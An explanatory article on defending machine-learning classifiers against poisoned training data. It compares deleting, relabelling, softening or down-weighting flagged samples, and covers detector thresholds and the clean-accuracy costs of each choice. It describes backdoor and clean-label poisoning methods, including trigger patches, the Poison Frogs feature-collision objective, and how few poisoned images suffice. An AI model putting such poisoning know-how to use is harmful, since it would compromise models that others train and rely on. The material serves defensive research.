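# Removing or relabelling suspicious training samples, and what each costs in accuracy on clean data

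## Poisoned training data, detectors and the choices a defender has

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, alters or mislabels a small part of a machine-learning model's training set so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. A defender who suspects this usually runs a detector over the data before training to mark suspicious samples. The defender can then delete those samples, relabel them, or do something milder. Every detector also marks some clean samples, so each choice can reduce accuracy on clean data. The same problem arises without an attacker, because people and programs often mislabel data by accident.

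### How a classifier learns, and where bad labels come from

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list. It learns from samples that each pair an input with a label. For each sample, a loss function measures how far the model's probabilities are from the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. It is close to zero when p is close to one and becomes very large as p approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, one small batch of samples at a time, to reduce the average loss.

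This procedure doesn't check whether labels are correct. A wrong label still influences the model, often more than a correct one. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the samples on which the model does badly influence each update most, and a mislabelled image is usually one of them.

*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011; first published in 1999) lists three causes of honest labelling errors: subjective judgement, as in rating the severity of a disease; data-entry mistakes; and labellers who lack the information to decide, such as a doctor who cannot run every test. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes sources of error that come with large datasets: crowd workers who vary in how careful they are, labels scraped from search engines,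 and hand-written rules that label a whole dataset automatically.

Attackers use the same openings. A hired annotator can deliberately mislabel samples, and someone with no access to the labelling can leave doctored images on the web for a data-collecting program to pick up. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a demonstration that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a very large collection of web images, by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to.

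### Flipped labels, backdoors and clean labels

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels but not the inputs, for example by marking a spam message as legitimate mail. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, tested a worst case in which the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm and picks the most damaging labels to flip, one at a time. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error of a simple linear classifier rose 2.8-fold on breast-cancer data, 4.5-fold on spam and 6-fold on handwritten digits. The attacker usually aims to make the model worse overall, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that this may take a large share of poisoned samples. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies label flipping to models that classify the rows of a table, marking malicious rows as benign,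 and measures only the fall in ordinary accuracy.

A backdoor is meant to leave the model behaving normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training inputs and relabels them as a target class. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) labelled stop signs bearing a yellow Post-it note as speed-limit signs. The trained network responded reliably to the note and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on unmarked signs. Turner and colleagues planted a backdoor of this type with only 75 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small pictures in ten classes.

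The trigger need not appear in the training data. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack called FLIP, which computes which labels to change so that a model trained on untouched images learns a backdoor. Changing 1,500 labels in CIFAR-10, or 3%, made the model classify 99.7% of triggered test images from one class as the attacker's class and lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points.

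Clean-label poisoning works the other way round: the labels are right and the content is altered. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a model to mistake one particular airplane for a frog. They took a picture of a frog, b, and searched for a new picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the airplane and f(x) stands for the picture's features, the numbers that the network computes in its second-to-last layer. The first term draws the new picture towards the airplane in the network's internal representation. The second keeps it looking like the original frog, so that an honest labeller calls it a frog. Training then assigns that region of feature space to frogs, and the airplane goes with it. In a separate test with dogs and fish, where only the last layer was open to training, one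 poisoned image always sufficed. With every layer in training, the frog attack needed about 50 and worked up to 60% of the time.

Backdoor attacks can also use correctly labelled samples. Adding a patch to correctly labelled pictures of birds has little effect on its own, because a network can already learn the label from the bird. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the pictures slightly first, making the bird hard for a network to recognise and the patch easier to learn. Human inspection is weak protection against such changes. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned samples with altered content and unchanged labels.

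### From scores to flags, and how to judge the result

A detector gives every training sample a score for how suspicious it looks. One of the oldest scores is the share of the 20 samples with the closest features that carry a different label. If 18 of the 20 have a different label, the score is 0.9. Every sample that scores above the detection threshold is flagged, whether or not it is bad. Lowering the threshold flags more bad samples, but also more good ones.

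Recall is the share of bad samples that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are bad, and it can be low even when the other two measures look good. In *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022) planted 1,000 backdoored images in CIFAR-10 and applied a nearest-neighbour filter. Recall was 96.8% and the false positive rate was about 11%. The filter therefore flagged 968 poisoned images and roughly 5,400 of the 49,000 clean ones, which gives a precision of about 15%.

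Two further measures describe the final model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary, unmanipulated test data. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Papers calculate attack success rate differently. Turner and colleagues leave out test inputs that already belong to the target class. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes them, so a flawless, unpoisoned model would score 10% on ten equally common classes. Zero is not always the right target either, because Dey and Islam found that a model trained on entirely clean labels still classifies 6.1% of dog images carrying the trigger as cats through ordinary confusion.

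Detecting bad labels accurately does not guarantee a good model after retraining. Dey and Islam compared their own audit with Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors. Confident Learning ranked the bad labels better on two of their four class pairs, but in the dog-to-cat test it left the attack success rate after retraining 2.6 times as high as their audit did. Evaluating any defence therefore requires testing a retrained model as well as measuring detection.

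### What a defender can do with a flagged sample

There are six basic actions, and five of them amount to setting two quantities in the loss. One is a weight w, which says how much the sample counts. The other is a target q, which spreads a total probability of one over the classes. The sample then contributes

w × Σ q(c) × (−log p(c))

to the total, with the sum running over all classes c. An ordinary sample has w = 1 and all of q on its label. The table gives the settings for two pictures. One shows a horse with a small patch and the label "car". The other is a clean but unusual horse, correctly labelled, which the detector has flagged by mistake and takes for a deer. The even split and the weight of 0.2 are only illustrations.

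| Action | Weight w | Target for the patched horse | Target for the unusual horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | car | horse |
| Remove (filter) | 0 | none | none |
| Relabel (correct) | 1 | horse | deer |
| Discard only the label | image stays, without a label | the model's own guess | the model's own guess |
| Soften the label | 1 | half car, half horse | half horse, half deer |
| Give less weight | 0.2 | car | horse |

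The choice between deleting and correcting bad samples long predates its use in security. Brodley and Friedl trace deletion back to a 1972 method that kept only the samples that their three nearest neighbours classified correctly. *A Comparison of Noise Handling Techniques* (Teng, 2001) used decision trees on twelve datasets to compare leaving errors in, filtering them out and correcting them. Where the differences were statistically significant, correction beat deletion and deletion beat doing nothing, with two exceptions. The setting favoured correction, though. Teng's random errors affected the input values as well as the labels, and in most of the datasets more than half the samples contained a fault even at the 10% noise level, so deleting all of them would have left little to learn from. Deleting the poisoned samples leaves far more data when an attacker has poisoned only 1% of it.

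### The patched horse

Suppose the patched horse is one of several dozen patched pictures labelled "car". Thousands of other horses are labelled "horse", so the horse itself doesn't explain the label "car". If the defender keeps the patched pictures, the model learns that the patch means "car".

Wang and colleagues work this out for a linear model, where each class's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the model classifies both versions of the picture as labelled, each by a margin of at least τ, then the horse score beats the car score by at least τ without the patch, and the car score beats the horse score by at least τ with it. Adding the patch therefore shifts the difference between the scores by at least 2τ, twice the margin guaranteed for the horse without the patch.

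If the defender removes the picture, the model learns nothing from it about patches or horses. Any patched pictures that the detector missed still train the model to link the patch to the attacker's target class. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 50 patched pictures in CIFAR-10 were enough to make the model classify over 90% of triggered test images as the target class.

Relabelling a poisoned sample does more than removing it, because the model then trains on a patched horse labelled "horse", a direct counterexample to the rule that patches mean cars. Training on triggered images with their true labels can make a model unlearn a backdoor, and Wang and colleagues use corrected samples this way to offset the poisoned ones that the filter misses.

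A defender who discards only the label can still train on the sample, using a method for partly labelled data. These methods commonly have the model predict the missing labels and then train it on its own predictions. The model will probably predict "horse", which has an effect similar to relabelling, unless it has already learned the backdoor, in which case it will predict "car" and restore the attacker's label.

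Softening a label and lowering a sample's weight both reduce the sample's influence, but only softening changes the target. With a target of half car and half horse, the loss is lowest when the model gives a patched horse equal odds of being either, so the patch keeps only some of its effect. With a lower weight, the target is still "car", and a large model that trains for long enough may fit it anyway.

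### The unusual horse

The second picture shows a horse from behind, in falling snow. The detector flagged it because most of its neighbours in feature space are deer. If the defender keeps it, the model learns that horses can look like this. Rare but correct examples like this one contribute disproportionately to accuracy. George and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, credit them with the last few per cent of test accuracy in the best classifiers.

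Removing the image does little harm if the training set has other snowy horses, but may do a good deal if this was the only one, since the model may then get similar pictures wrong. Relabelling is worse because it replaces the correct label with "deer", an error known as over-correction, and trains the model to repeat the mistake. Softening the label adds unwarranted uncertainty. Discarding the label keeps the image in training, and a good guess restores "horse", but a model that makes the same mistake as the detector will guess "deer". Lowering the image's weight does the least damage of the five interventions, because the label stays correct and only has less influence on training.

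So the action that helps most with the patched horse does the most harm with the snowy one, and the defender cannot tell from the flag alone which is which. Wang and colleagues' filter has 15% precision, so it would wrongly flag between five and six images for every poisoned one it caught. They relabel only the flagged samples with confident predictions.

### When the label is already right

How much relabelling can repair depends on what the attacker changed. FLIP changes only the labels, so restoring the true ones would in principle recover the original dataset. With the patched horse, the attacker also changed the image, so relabelling corrects the label but leaves the patch in place.

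Relabelling does not stop clean-label poisoning, because the labels are already correct. The poisoned frog image is labelled "frog", so a perfect relabelling method would keep that label and leave the attack as strong as before. The same is true of the distorted bird image with a patch, which is labelled "bird". In that case, the harm comes from pairing the patch with a correct label. Deleting the sample removes that pairing, and giving the sample less weight in training weakens it.

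An imperfect relabelling method may add false labels to the training set. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, observe that poisoned frogs sit among airplanes in feature space because the attack moved them there. The frogs are correctly labelled, but a rule that copies the neighbours' label would relabel them as airplanes. That might still protect the one airplane under attack. Peri and colleagues delete such samples instead. In their test against the frog attack, their neighbour-based filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones.

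## How the detection threshold sets the loss of clean data

The filter of Peri and colleagues deleted 0.6% of the clean images along with nearly all the poison. The nearest-neighbour filter of Wang and colleagues flagged about 11% of the clean samples. Clean samples often outnumber poisoned ones by fifty or a thousand to one, so 11% of them can be many times the total number of poisoned samples. The threshold sets how much clean data a defender loses, but the amount of poison caught also depends on how much the dataset contained.

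### Precision falls as poison gets rarer

Wang and colleagues measured a recall of 96.8% and a false positive rate of 11.05% for their filter, with 1,000 poisoned images among 50,000. The table applies these rates to other amounts of poison, which is a simplification because a detector's scores can shift when the data change.

| Poisoned images among 50,000 | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
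|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,840 | 4,973 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 968 | 5,415 | 15% |
| 50 | 48 | 5,519 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 5,525 | 0% |

The defender loses roughly 5,000 to 5,500 clean images in every row. This removes 968 of the poisoned images when the data contains 1,000, but the loss is about the same when there are none to remove. The row for 50 poisoned images matters in practice because about 50 patched images can be enough to plant a backdoor.

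For the general case, let π be the share of samples that are bad, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Among N samples the detector flags rπN bad ones and f(1 − π)N clean ones, so

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The same relation is easier to use in the form of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

The last factor is the odds that a randomly chosen sample is bad before a detector is run. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f. For Wang and colleagues' filter, r/f is about 8.8, so at 2% poison the odds rise from 1:49 to 8.8:49, which gives a precision of 15%. Peri and colleagues' filter, with a recall of 99.9%, has a ratio of about 166. Its precision would be 77% at 2% poison, but at 0.1%, six in seven of its flags would fall on clean samples.

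Raising the threshold lowers f and usually lowers r too. With 50 poisoned images and unchanged recall, Wang and colleagues' filter would have to flag fewer than 50 of the 49,950 clean images to reach a precision of one half. That is about a hundredth of the number of clean images it flags now.

Like a better threshold, knowing the attacker's target class can reduce the loss of clean data. A backdoor attacker gives all the poisoned images one label, so a defender who knew that label could search only the 6,000 images that have it. The filter would then flag the same 968 poisoned images but only about 550 clean ones, assuming that it errs equally often in every class. Precision would rise from 15% to 64%. Two older detectors that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, activation clustering and spectral signatures, assume that the defender knows the target class.

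The loss of clean data also depends on the quality of the score. Wang and colleagues compute neighbours from features that a network learns without labels, by matching different versions of the same picture. They also tried features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. With those features, the filter kept only 22% of the clean images and still let through 5.3% of the poisoned ones. Its precision would then be about 2%.

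Even a good score rarely leaves a gap between clean and bad samples where the threshold could go. Networks tend to learn backdoored samples faster than ordinary ones, so an unusually low loss suggests a backdoor. But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out that some clean samples end training with losses just as low, so no fixed loss threshold separates the groups precisely. Its method uses the threshold only to raise the proportion of poisoned samples. It keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, trains the model to unlearn the other half, and ranks again. At best, one halving raises the poisoned share from 2% to 4%.

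### Choosing where to cut

Defenders have four common rules for setting the threshold, and each depends on different knowledge.

| Rule | What the defender must know | Clean data lost if there is no poison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a fixed share of the data | Roughly how much poison to expect | The whole share |
| Remove a multiple of the assumed number of bad samples | That number | The whole multiple |
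| Cut at a percentile of trusted scores | Verified clean samples that resemble the rest | About the percentage above the cut |
| Tune on validation data | Verified labels, and for a backdoor a way to test for it | Possibly none |

Removing a fixed share of the data implicitly assumes a poisoning rate. If the defender removes a share x of the data and a share π is poisoned, precision cannot exceed π/x and recall cannot exceed x/π, however good the ranking. When 0.1% of the data is poisoned, removing 5% means that at least 98% of the deleted samples are clean. Removing the same 5% when 20% is poisoned leaves at least three quarters of the poisoned samples in place.

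The second rule requires an explicit estimate. Spectral signatures, for instance, takes the expected number of poisoned images as an input. Suppose a defender expects 1,000 and removes 1.5 times as many to allow for mistakes in the ranking. If that estimate is right, even a perfect ranking loses 500 clean samples. If only 50 images are poisoned, at least 1,450 of those removed are clean, and if none are poisoned, all 1,500 are clean. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) object to such rules for this reason in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. They argue that the share of bad samples is hard to estimate, and that a wrong estimate does the most harm when there is no attack.

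They instead set the threshold at a percentile of the scores in a trusted set. If 99% of trusted samples score below the threshold, about 1% of clean samples elsewhere should score above it. The defender chooses the false positive rate and so can cap the loss of clean data without knowing how much poison there is. Precision still varies with the amount of poison. At a false positive rate of 1%, and with the recall of Wang and colleagues' filter, precision would be 66% with 1,000 poisoned images and 9% with 50.

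*Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (2025) compares several such thresholds for a system that transmits the meaning of data in compressed form. Setting the threshold at the highest clean score flagged no clean samples. Lowering it to the 98th percentile of clean scores caught every poisoned sample at every poisoning rate tested. The 99th percentile caught nearly all of them and was more accurate overall because it flagged fewer clean samples.

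Other versions set the threshold using the average and standard deviation of the trusted scores. *De-Pois* (2021) places it 1.96 standard deviations below the average, on a scale where low scores are suspicious. For CIFAR-10 that is −0.5726 − 1.96 × 0.2109, or about −0.986. If clean scores follow a bell curve, 2.5% of them fall below the threshold. In a small study of handwritten digits, Smutny (2025) used the average itself as the threshold. This caught fainter alterations than an uncalibrated threshold did, but with a steady number of false alarms. This is expected, because half the clean images fall on the suspicious side of the average if their scores are symmetrical.

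All these versions require the trusted set to be clean. By default, *De-Pois* assumes that a fifth of the training data is verified, which for CIFAR-10 means 10,000 images. Han and colleagues cite a test of five defences that depend on a clean reference set, all of which failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One of them did worse than random guessing with a single poisoned image among 100. Their own method, SAGE, needs fewer verified samples, but some of them must be confirmed poison. Against attacks without a trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 while discarding under 2% of the data, so roughly half or more of its deletions were correct.

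Some defenders have no trusted set and build a substitute. Wang and colleagues treat the images that pass their filter as clean and use them to decide which flagged images to relabel. A flagged image gets a new label only if its neighbours' agreement on that label is stronger than the agreement found for 80% of the accepted images. Because they do not know how many images are poisoned, Wang and colleagues do not fix the number to relabel in advance.

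A defender can also calibrate the threshold on known bad samples. George and colleagues assign a random part of the training data to an invented extra class. Those labels are certainly wrong, so their scores can stand in for those of real mislabelled samples, and setting the threshold at a percentile of them fixes the recall instead of the false positive rate. The method assumes that real errors resemble the planted ones, which an attacker who picks samples deliberately has no reason to ensure.

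### An adaptive threshold on data without poison

A detector could also set the amount of data to remove based on the pattern of scores in each dataset. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for pictures paired with text. It measures six features of each pair, such as whether the text resembles the texts of similar pictures and whether it contains a phrase that recurs unusually often. It uses these features to make five rankings, then counts how many rankings place each pair in their most suspicious 10%.

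TraceGuard then tries several cuts down one of the rankings. For each cut, the contrast c is the average count among the pairs above the cut minus the average among the rest. TraceGuard picks the share p that maximises p × (c − 2) among cuts with a contrast of at least 1. A further step can replace that selection with a better-defined group, such as all the pairs that share a rare phrase.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The share of clean pairs it removed ranged from zero to 16.2%. Its precision was low against the BadCLIP++ attack, in which only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned. TraceGuard removed 5% of the data, including every poisoned pair, so about 94% of what it removed was clean.

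Comparisons with a fixed 5% cut show that the choice of samples matters as well as the number removed. On five attacks, the fixed cut left attack success rates between 59% and 100%, while TraceGuard left at most 3.2%. In two of the five, TraceGuard also removed 5% of the data, so its advantage there came from choosing different samples. The amount mattered when Li and colleagues raised the share of BadCLIP++ poison to 20%. The adaptive rule then removed 20.07% of the data and left an attack success rate of 4%, compared with 97.6% for the fixed cut.

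A rule given the true poisoning rate can still remove the wrong samples. In an attack called TokenSwap, with half the data poisoned, TraceGuard and a rule given that rate each removed half the data. TraceGuard caught 92% of the poison and the other rule caught 51%, because it ranked the samples less accurately. In another attack, with 20% of the data poisoned, the rule given the rate did better. It reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero, while TraceGuard found 3.4% of the poison and left the attack 90% successful.

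Li and colleagues also ran TraceGuard on collections with no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of an equal mixture of four sources. It removed clean data partly because its selection rule defaults to the smallest share it tests when no cut reaches the required contrast.

The losses in the mixture were very uneven:

| Source within the poison-free mixture | Share removed |
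|---|---|
| CC3M | 41.4% |
| CIRR | 25.8% |
| COCO, training part | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.7% |

CC3M lost only 5% on its own but eight times as much in the mixture, because TraceGuard ranks each pair against the rest of the collection, and a pair that is typical of its own dataset can look unusual among pairs from others. A false positive rate measured on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another. Thresholds based on trusted percentiles have the same problem, because a trusted set drawn from COCO would not cap the losses in CC3M. Li and colleagues note that unequal removal also changes the make-up of the remaining data.

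The opposite failure occurred at low poisoning rates. On versions of the BadCLIP++ data resampled to various poisoning rates below 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of each dataset but none of the poisoned samples. The adaptive rule could not detect that it was removing the wrong samples.

### Tuning on validation data

A defender can set the threshold without reasoning about scores by training a model at each of several thresholds and keeping the one that does best on held-out validation data. George and colleagues tested this on 19 text and tabular datasets, training about three million models. The labels came from hand-written rules, which got between 3% and 50% of them wrong. The researchers ranked the samples with a detector and tried deleting none, then the least trusted 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. They chose the share to delete, together with the models' other settings, by the loss on a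 validation set.

When the validation labels contained the same kind of errors as the training labels, filtering brought no gain. Tuning usually resulted in no deletions, and when it did result in a filter, the model tended to be worse than one trained on everything. This is because learning a systematic error raises the validation score when both sets contain that error. For example, if a rule marks every message with a certain word as spam, a model that learns the mistake will score well on validation messages labelled by the same rule, and deleting the mislabelled training messages will lower its score.

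With a clean validation set, filtering improved the final model most of the time, although a few detectors still did no better than deleting samples at random or deleting nothing. The comparison was demanding because the authors also tuned the models trained on all the data, and a well-tuned model can resist some label noise on its own. They conclude that a defender with enough verified samples to tune a threshold could train on those samples directly, and that using them only to pick a threshold wastes much of their value.

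The benchmark also shows why detection scores alone are a poor guide to setting the threshold. Detectors that ranked the bad labels better led to better models, but the correlation was mild. Most detectors deleted disproportionately many samples from the rarer classes, which are harder to learn and so look more suspicious. Using a separate cutoff for each class to correct this helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

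George and colleagues do not study deliberate poisoning, and the lesson about clean validation data probably does not carry over to backdoors. A successful backdoor barely changes ordinary accuracy, so removing the poison would do little to improve accuracy on a clean validation set, and losing clean samples along with it could lower that accuracy. Tuning could again settle on no filtering, this time even with perfect validation labels. To choose a threshold against a backdoor by trial, the defender would also need to measure attack success, which requires the trigger or a good guess at it.

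### The most that correction could gain

The same benchmark contains two ideal cases that no real defender can reach. In perfect removal, the model trains on every correctly labelled sample and nothing else. In perfect relabelling, it trains on the whole dataset with every wrong label put right. If A stands for clean accuracy, then

largest possible gain = A(perfect relabelling) − A(perfect removal)

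With a flawless detector, this is the most that correcting bad samples could gain over deleting them. George and colleagues measure test loss instead of accuracy, on a scale where training on everything scores 200 and perfect removal scores 100, so a correction method has to score below 100 to beat perfect removal.

How much relabelling gains over removal depends on how much useful material the bad samples contain. With 1,000 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, perfect removal leaves 49,000 images and perfect relabelling leaves 50,000, so relabelling adds little. In the benchmark's collection of Hausa texts, half the labels are wrong, and correcting them would double the usable data. Labelling rules also tend to fail on particular kinds of input, so deleting all the mislabelled samples can leave the model with few examples of those kinds. Even so, on data labelled by rules, perfect removal consistently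 beat training on everything.

A real detector widens the gap between deleting and relabelling because it also flags clean images. Wang and colleagues' filter flags almost 6,400 images when 1,000 are poisoned. Deleting them leaves about 43,600, whereas a perfect relabeller would keep all 50,000 and confirm the labels of the 5,400 clean ones. Most of the extra gain from relabelling therefore comes from correctly labelling clean images that the detector wrongly flagged. An automatic relabeller that uses the same features as the detector is likely to make errors on these images too.

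Human review of suspicious samples can work better than automatic removal or relabelling. George and colleagues also simulated careful review by assigning the true labels to the 10% of samples that each detector scored as least trustworthy. On most datasets, this improved the model more than correcting a random 10%. The detector is then used only to select samples for review, so a false alarm takes a little of the reviewer's time but loses no data.

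Correcting the labels of dirty-label backdoor samples may help mostly by lowering the attack success rate, so clean accuracy can fail to reflect much of the benefit. Clean-label poisoned samples already have correct labels, so there is nothing to relabel.

### What to compare the defended model with

Studies of backdoor defences usually measure the loss of accuracy by comparing the poisoned model before and after the defence. For filtering, Han and colleagues instead require that a model trained on the cleaned data be nearly as accurate as one trained on the original, unpoisoned data. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, show how much the results can differ between these two standards.

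For each poisoned model they train a twin with the same recipe, training schedule and random seed, but without the poison. (The software they used would not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins had ten poisoned images or fewer, too few to plant a working backdoor.) They then apply the same defence to both. With Q for clean accuracy, this gives two quantities:

reported cost = Q(poisoned model) − Q(poisoned model after defence)

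twin's loss = Q(twin) − Q(twin after defence)

They call the second the tare, after the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts when weighing goods. It measures the defence's effect on a model that had nothing wrong with it.

A configuration error in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, made some defences appear to improve the model. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller steps, which raises accuracy. For three of the sixteen attacks, the configuration file scheduled the first reduction in step size for the moment when training stopped, so the models were less accurate than they should have been before any defence was applied. Defences that include further training on clean data recovered the missing accuracy, and the benchmark recorded this gain as a negative cost.

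Xu and colleagues tested the explanation by changing only the schedule. Under the faulty schedule, three such defences raised the accuracy of the never-poisoned twins for the WaNet attack by an average of 1.84 points. Under a normal schedule, they lowered it by 0.78 points. For the BadNets attack, switching the twins to the faulty schedule turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. One published defence had a higher reported average accuracy than the undefended models, 91.70% against 91.34%. It also raised the WaNet twin's accuracy under the faulty schedule and lowered it under the normal one.

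The reported accuracy loss can also be too low because it leaves out the damage done by the attack itself. The BadNets models, with 10% of their data poisoned, started 2.06 points below their undefended twins, the models the defender would have had without the attack. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on clean data, had a reported loss of 1.01 points, so the total loss relative to the twins was 3.07 points. The defence caused only part of that, and Xu and colleagues warn that their method cannot determine exactly how much is due to removing the backdoor.

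Choosing a threshold with knowledge of the attack also makes a defence look better than it is. ANP, one of the defences compared, switches off suspicious units in a trained network and needs a threshold to decide how many. The benchmark chose this threshold using attack success on the test set, which a real defender cannot do. With a rule that did not use attack success, the twin's loss on BadNets rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

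A defender who only suspects poisoning needs both quantities. If p is the probability that the model carries a backdoor, the expected cost of applying the defence is

(1 − p) × twin's loss + p × reported cost

Published tables give the accuracy loss only for p = 1, when the model certainly has a backdoor. SAU, a defence that trains the backdoor out of a finished model, had a reported loss of 1.39 points, but it lowered the accuracy of the backdoor-free twin by 2.70 points. For someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of a backdoor, the expected loss is about 2.6 points, nearly double the published figure.

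These tests mostly cover repairs to trained models, so their figures do not apply to filters that delete samples before training. ABL is the tested defence closest to such a filter. It picks out low-loss samples and trains the model to unlearn them. It lowered the accuracy of the BadNets twins by 33 points on average, compared with a reported drop of about 9, probably because it makes the model unlearn clean samples when the data is clean.

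The comparison is easy to repeat in other settings. One trains a model on clean data, runs the detector on those data with the same threshold rule, deletes whatever it flags, trains again and measures the difference in accuracy. Li and colleagues ran a related control with TraceGuard, in single training runs. Under an attack called Shadowcast on a model that describes pictures, clean accuracy fell 18 points, from 90.2% without a defence to 72.0% after filtering. Accuracy was 69.5% when they deleted only the poisoned samples and kept every clean one, so the false positives had not caused the fall. The poisoned samples had been raising accuracy on the clean test, and any filter that removed them would have lowered it.

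## Removing every flagged sample

The simplest response to a flag is to delete the sample and train on the rest. This can lower clean accuracy because the model has fewer samples to learn from and because some deleted samples may have no close substitute in the remaining data. The second effect usually matters more when each class has thousands of samples, since ordinary samples have close substitutes but rare ones, like the snowy horse, may not. Detectors are also especially likely to flag rare samples.

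### Majority and consensus filters

Brodley and Friedl studied this trade-off in 1999. They split the training data into four parts, trained three kinds of classifier on three of the parts, and used each classifier to label the fourth. Repeating this for every part gave each sample three predicted labels. Their majority filter removes a sample if at least two of these differ from its given label, and their consensus filter removes it only if all three do.

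Suppose each classifier wrongly rejects a good sample with probability p and wrongly accepts a bad one with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Then

| | Majority filter | Consensus filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of removing a good sample | 3p²(1 − p) + p³ | p³ |
| Chance of keeping a bad sample | 3q²(1 − q) + q³ | 1 − (1 − q)³ |

If p and q are both 20%, the majority filter removes about 10% of the good samples and keeps about 10% of the bad ones. The consensus filter removes under 1% of the good samples but keeps 49% of the bad ones.

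One of Brodley and Friedl's datasets held satellite measurements of 3,398 places, each labelled with one of eleven types of land cover. They swapped labels between types that experts tend to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. At the lowest noise level, the nearest-neighbour classifier rejected 18% of the good samples. If all three classifiers had that error rate and erred independently, the consensus filter would have removed 0.6% of the good samples. It removed 6%, so the classifiers were often wrong about the same places. Adding more classifiers to the vote therefore protects unusual samples only to a limited extent.

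The table gives the accuracy of a decision tree trained on the land-cover data. Only some types had their labels swapped, so the share of wrong labels is lower than the nominal noise level.

| Noise level | Labels made wrong | No filter | Majority filter | Consensus filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 80.8% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
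| 20% | 14.2% | 75.9% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| 40% | 29.4% | 67.0% | 73.5% | 71.3% |

The consensus filter did better up to the 10% level and the majority filter did better from 20% upwards, although some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. This may be because the majority filter removed far fewer extra good samples for each extra bad one at high levels. At the 5% level, it removed only nine more bad samples than the consensus filter and about 295 more good ones. At 40%, it removed 263 more bad samples and about 407 more good ones. Brodley and Friedl recommend consensus filters when data are scarce and majority filters when they are plentiful.

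Another of their datasets shows how filtering can remove almost all of a rare class. It described days in an Australian bush region, graded from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe fire). Even before they added any noise, the majority filter removed 95% of the fire days, leaving about 49 of 972, and almost all of the days in the two most severe grades. It removed only 16% of the days without fire.

Yet the decision tree's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%. About 72% of the days had no fire, so a model that never predicted a fire would have scored about as well. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather measurements could not separate the grades, or that the grading was too subjective. In either case, overall accuracy did not show that the filter had removed nearly everything the model needed to predict fires. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns of the same risk for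 minority classes and groups. A defender can check for it by counting removals and measuring accuracy separately for each class.

### Why detectors confuse rare samples with bad ones

Many detectors look for samples whose labels a model would not predict from the rest of the data. Wrong labels fit that description, but so do correct labels on unusual samples. The memorisation score, which *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) sets out, makes the overlap precise. For a sample i with content x and label y,

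mem(i) = Pr[model trained with i predicts y for x] − Pr[model trained without i predicts y for x]

The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs, whose results vary. Suppose models label the snowy horse correctly 95% of the time when they train on it and 20% of the time when they don't. Its score is 0.75. For a horse mislabelled as a car, models might predict "car" 95% of the time when they train on it and 1% of the time when they don't, for a score of 0.94. An ordinary horse scores near zero, because the model can learn its label from other horses. A threshold on this score that flags the mislabelled horse can easily flag the snowy one too.

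The overlap also shows up inside trained networks. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the neurons associated with memorised samples. The network could no longer reproduce the noisy labels, but it also did worse on new data.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that removing memorised samples from the training set lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random samples. It also found that 1,462 of about 50,000 test images depended strongly on individual training images, and 1,298 of those depended strongly on only one. Deleting that one training image could make the model misclassify the test image.

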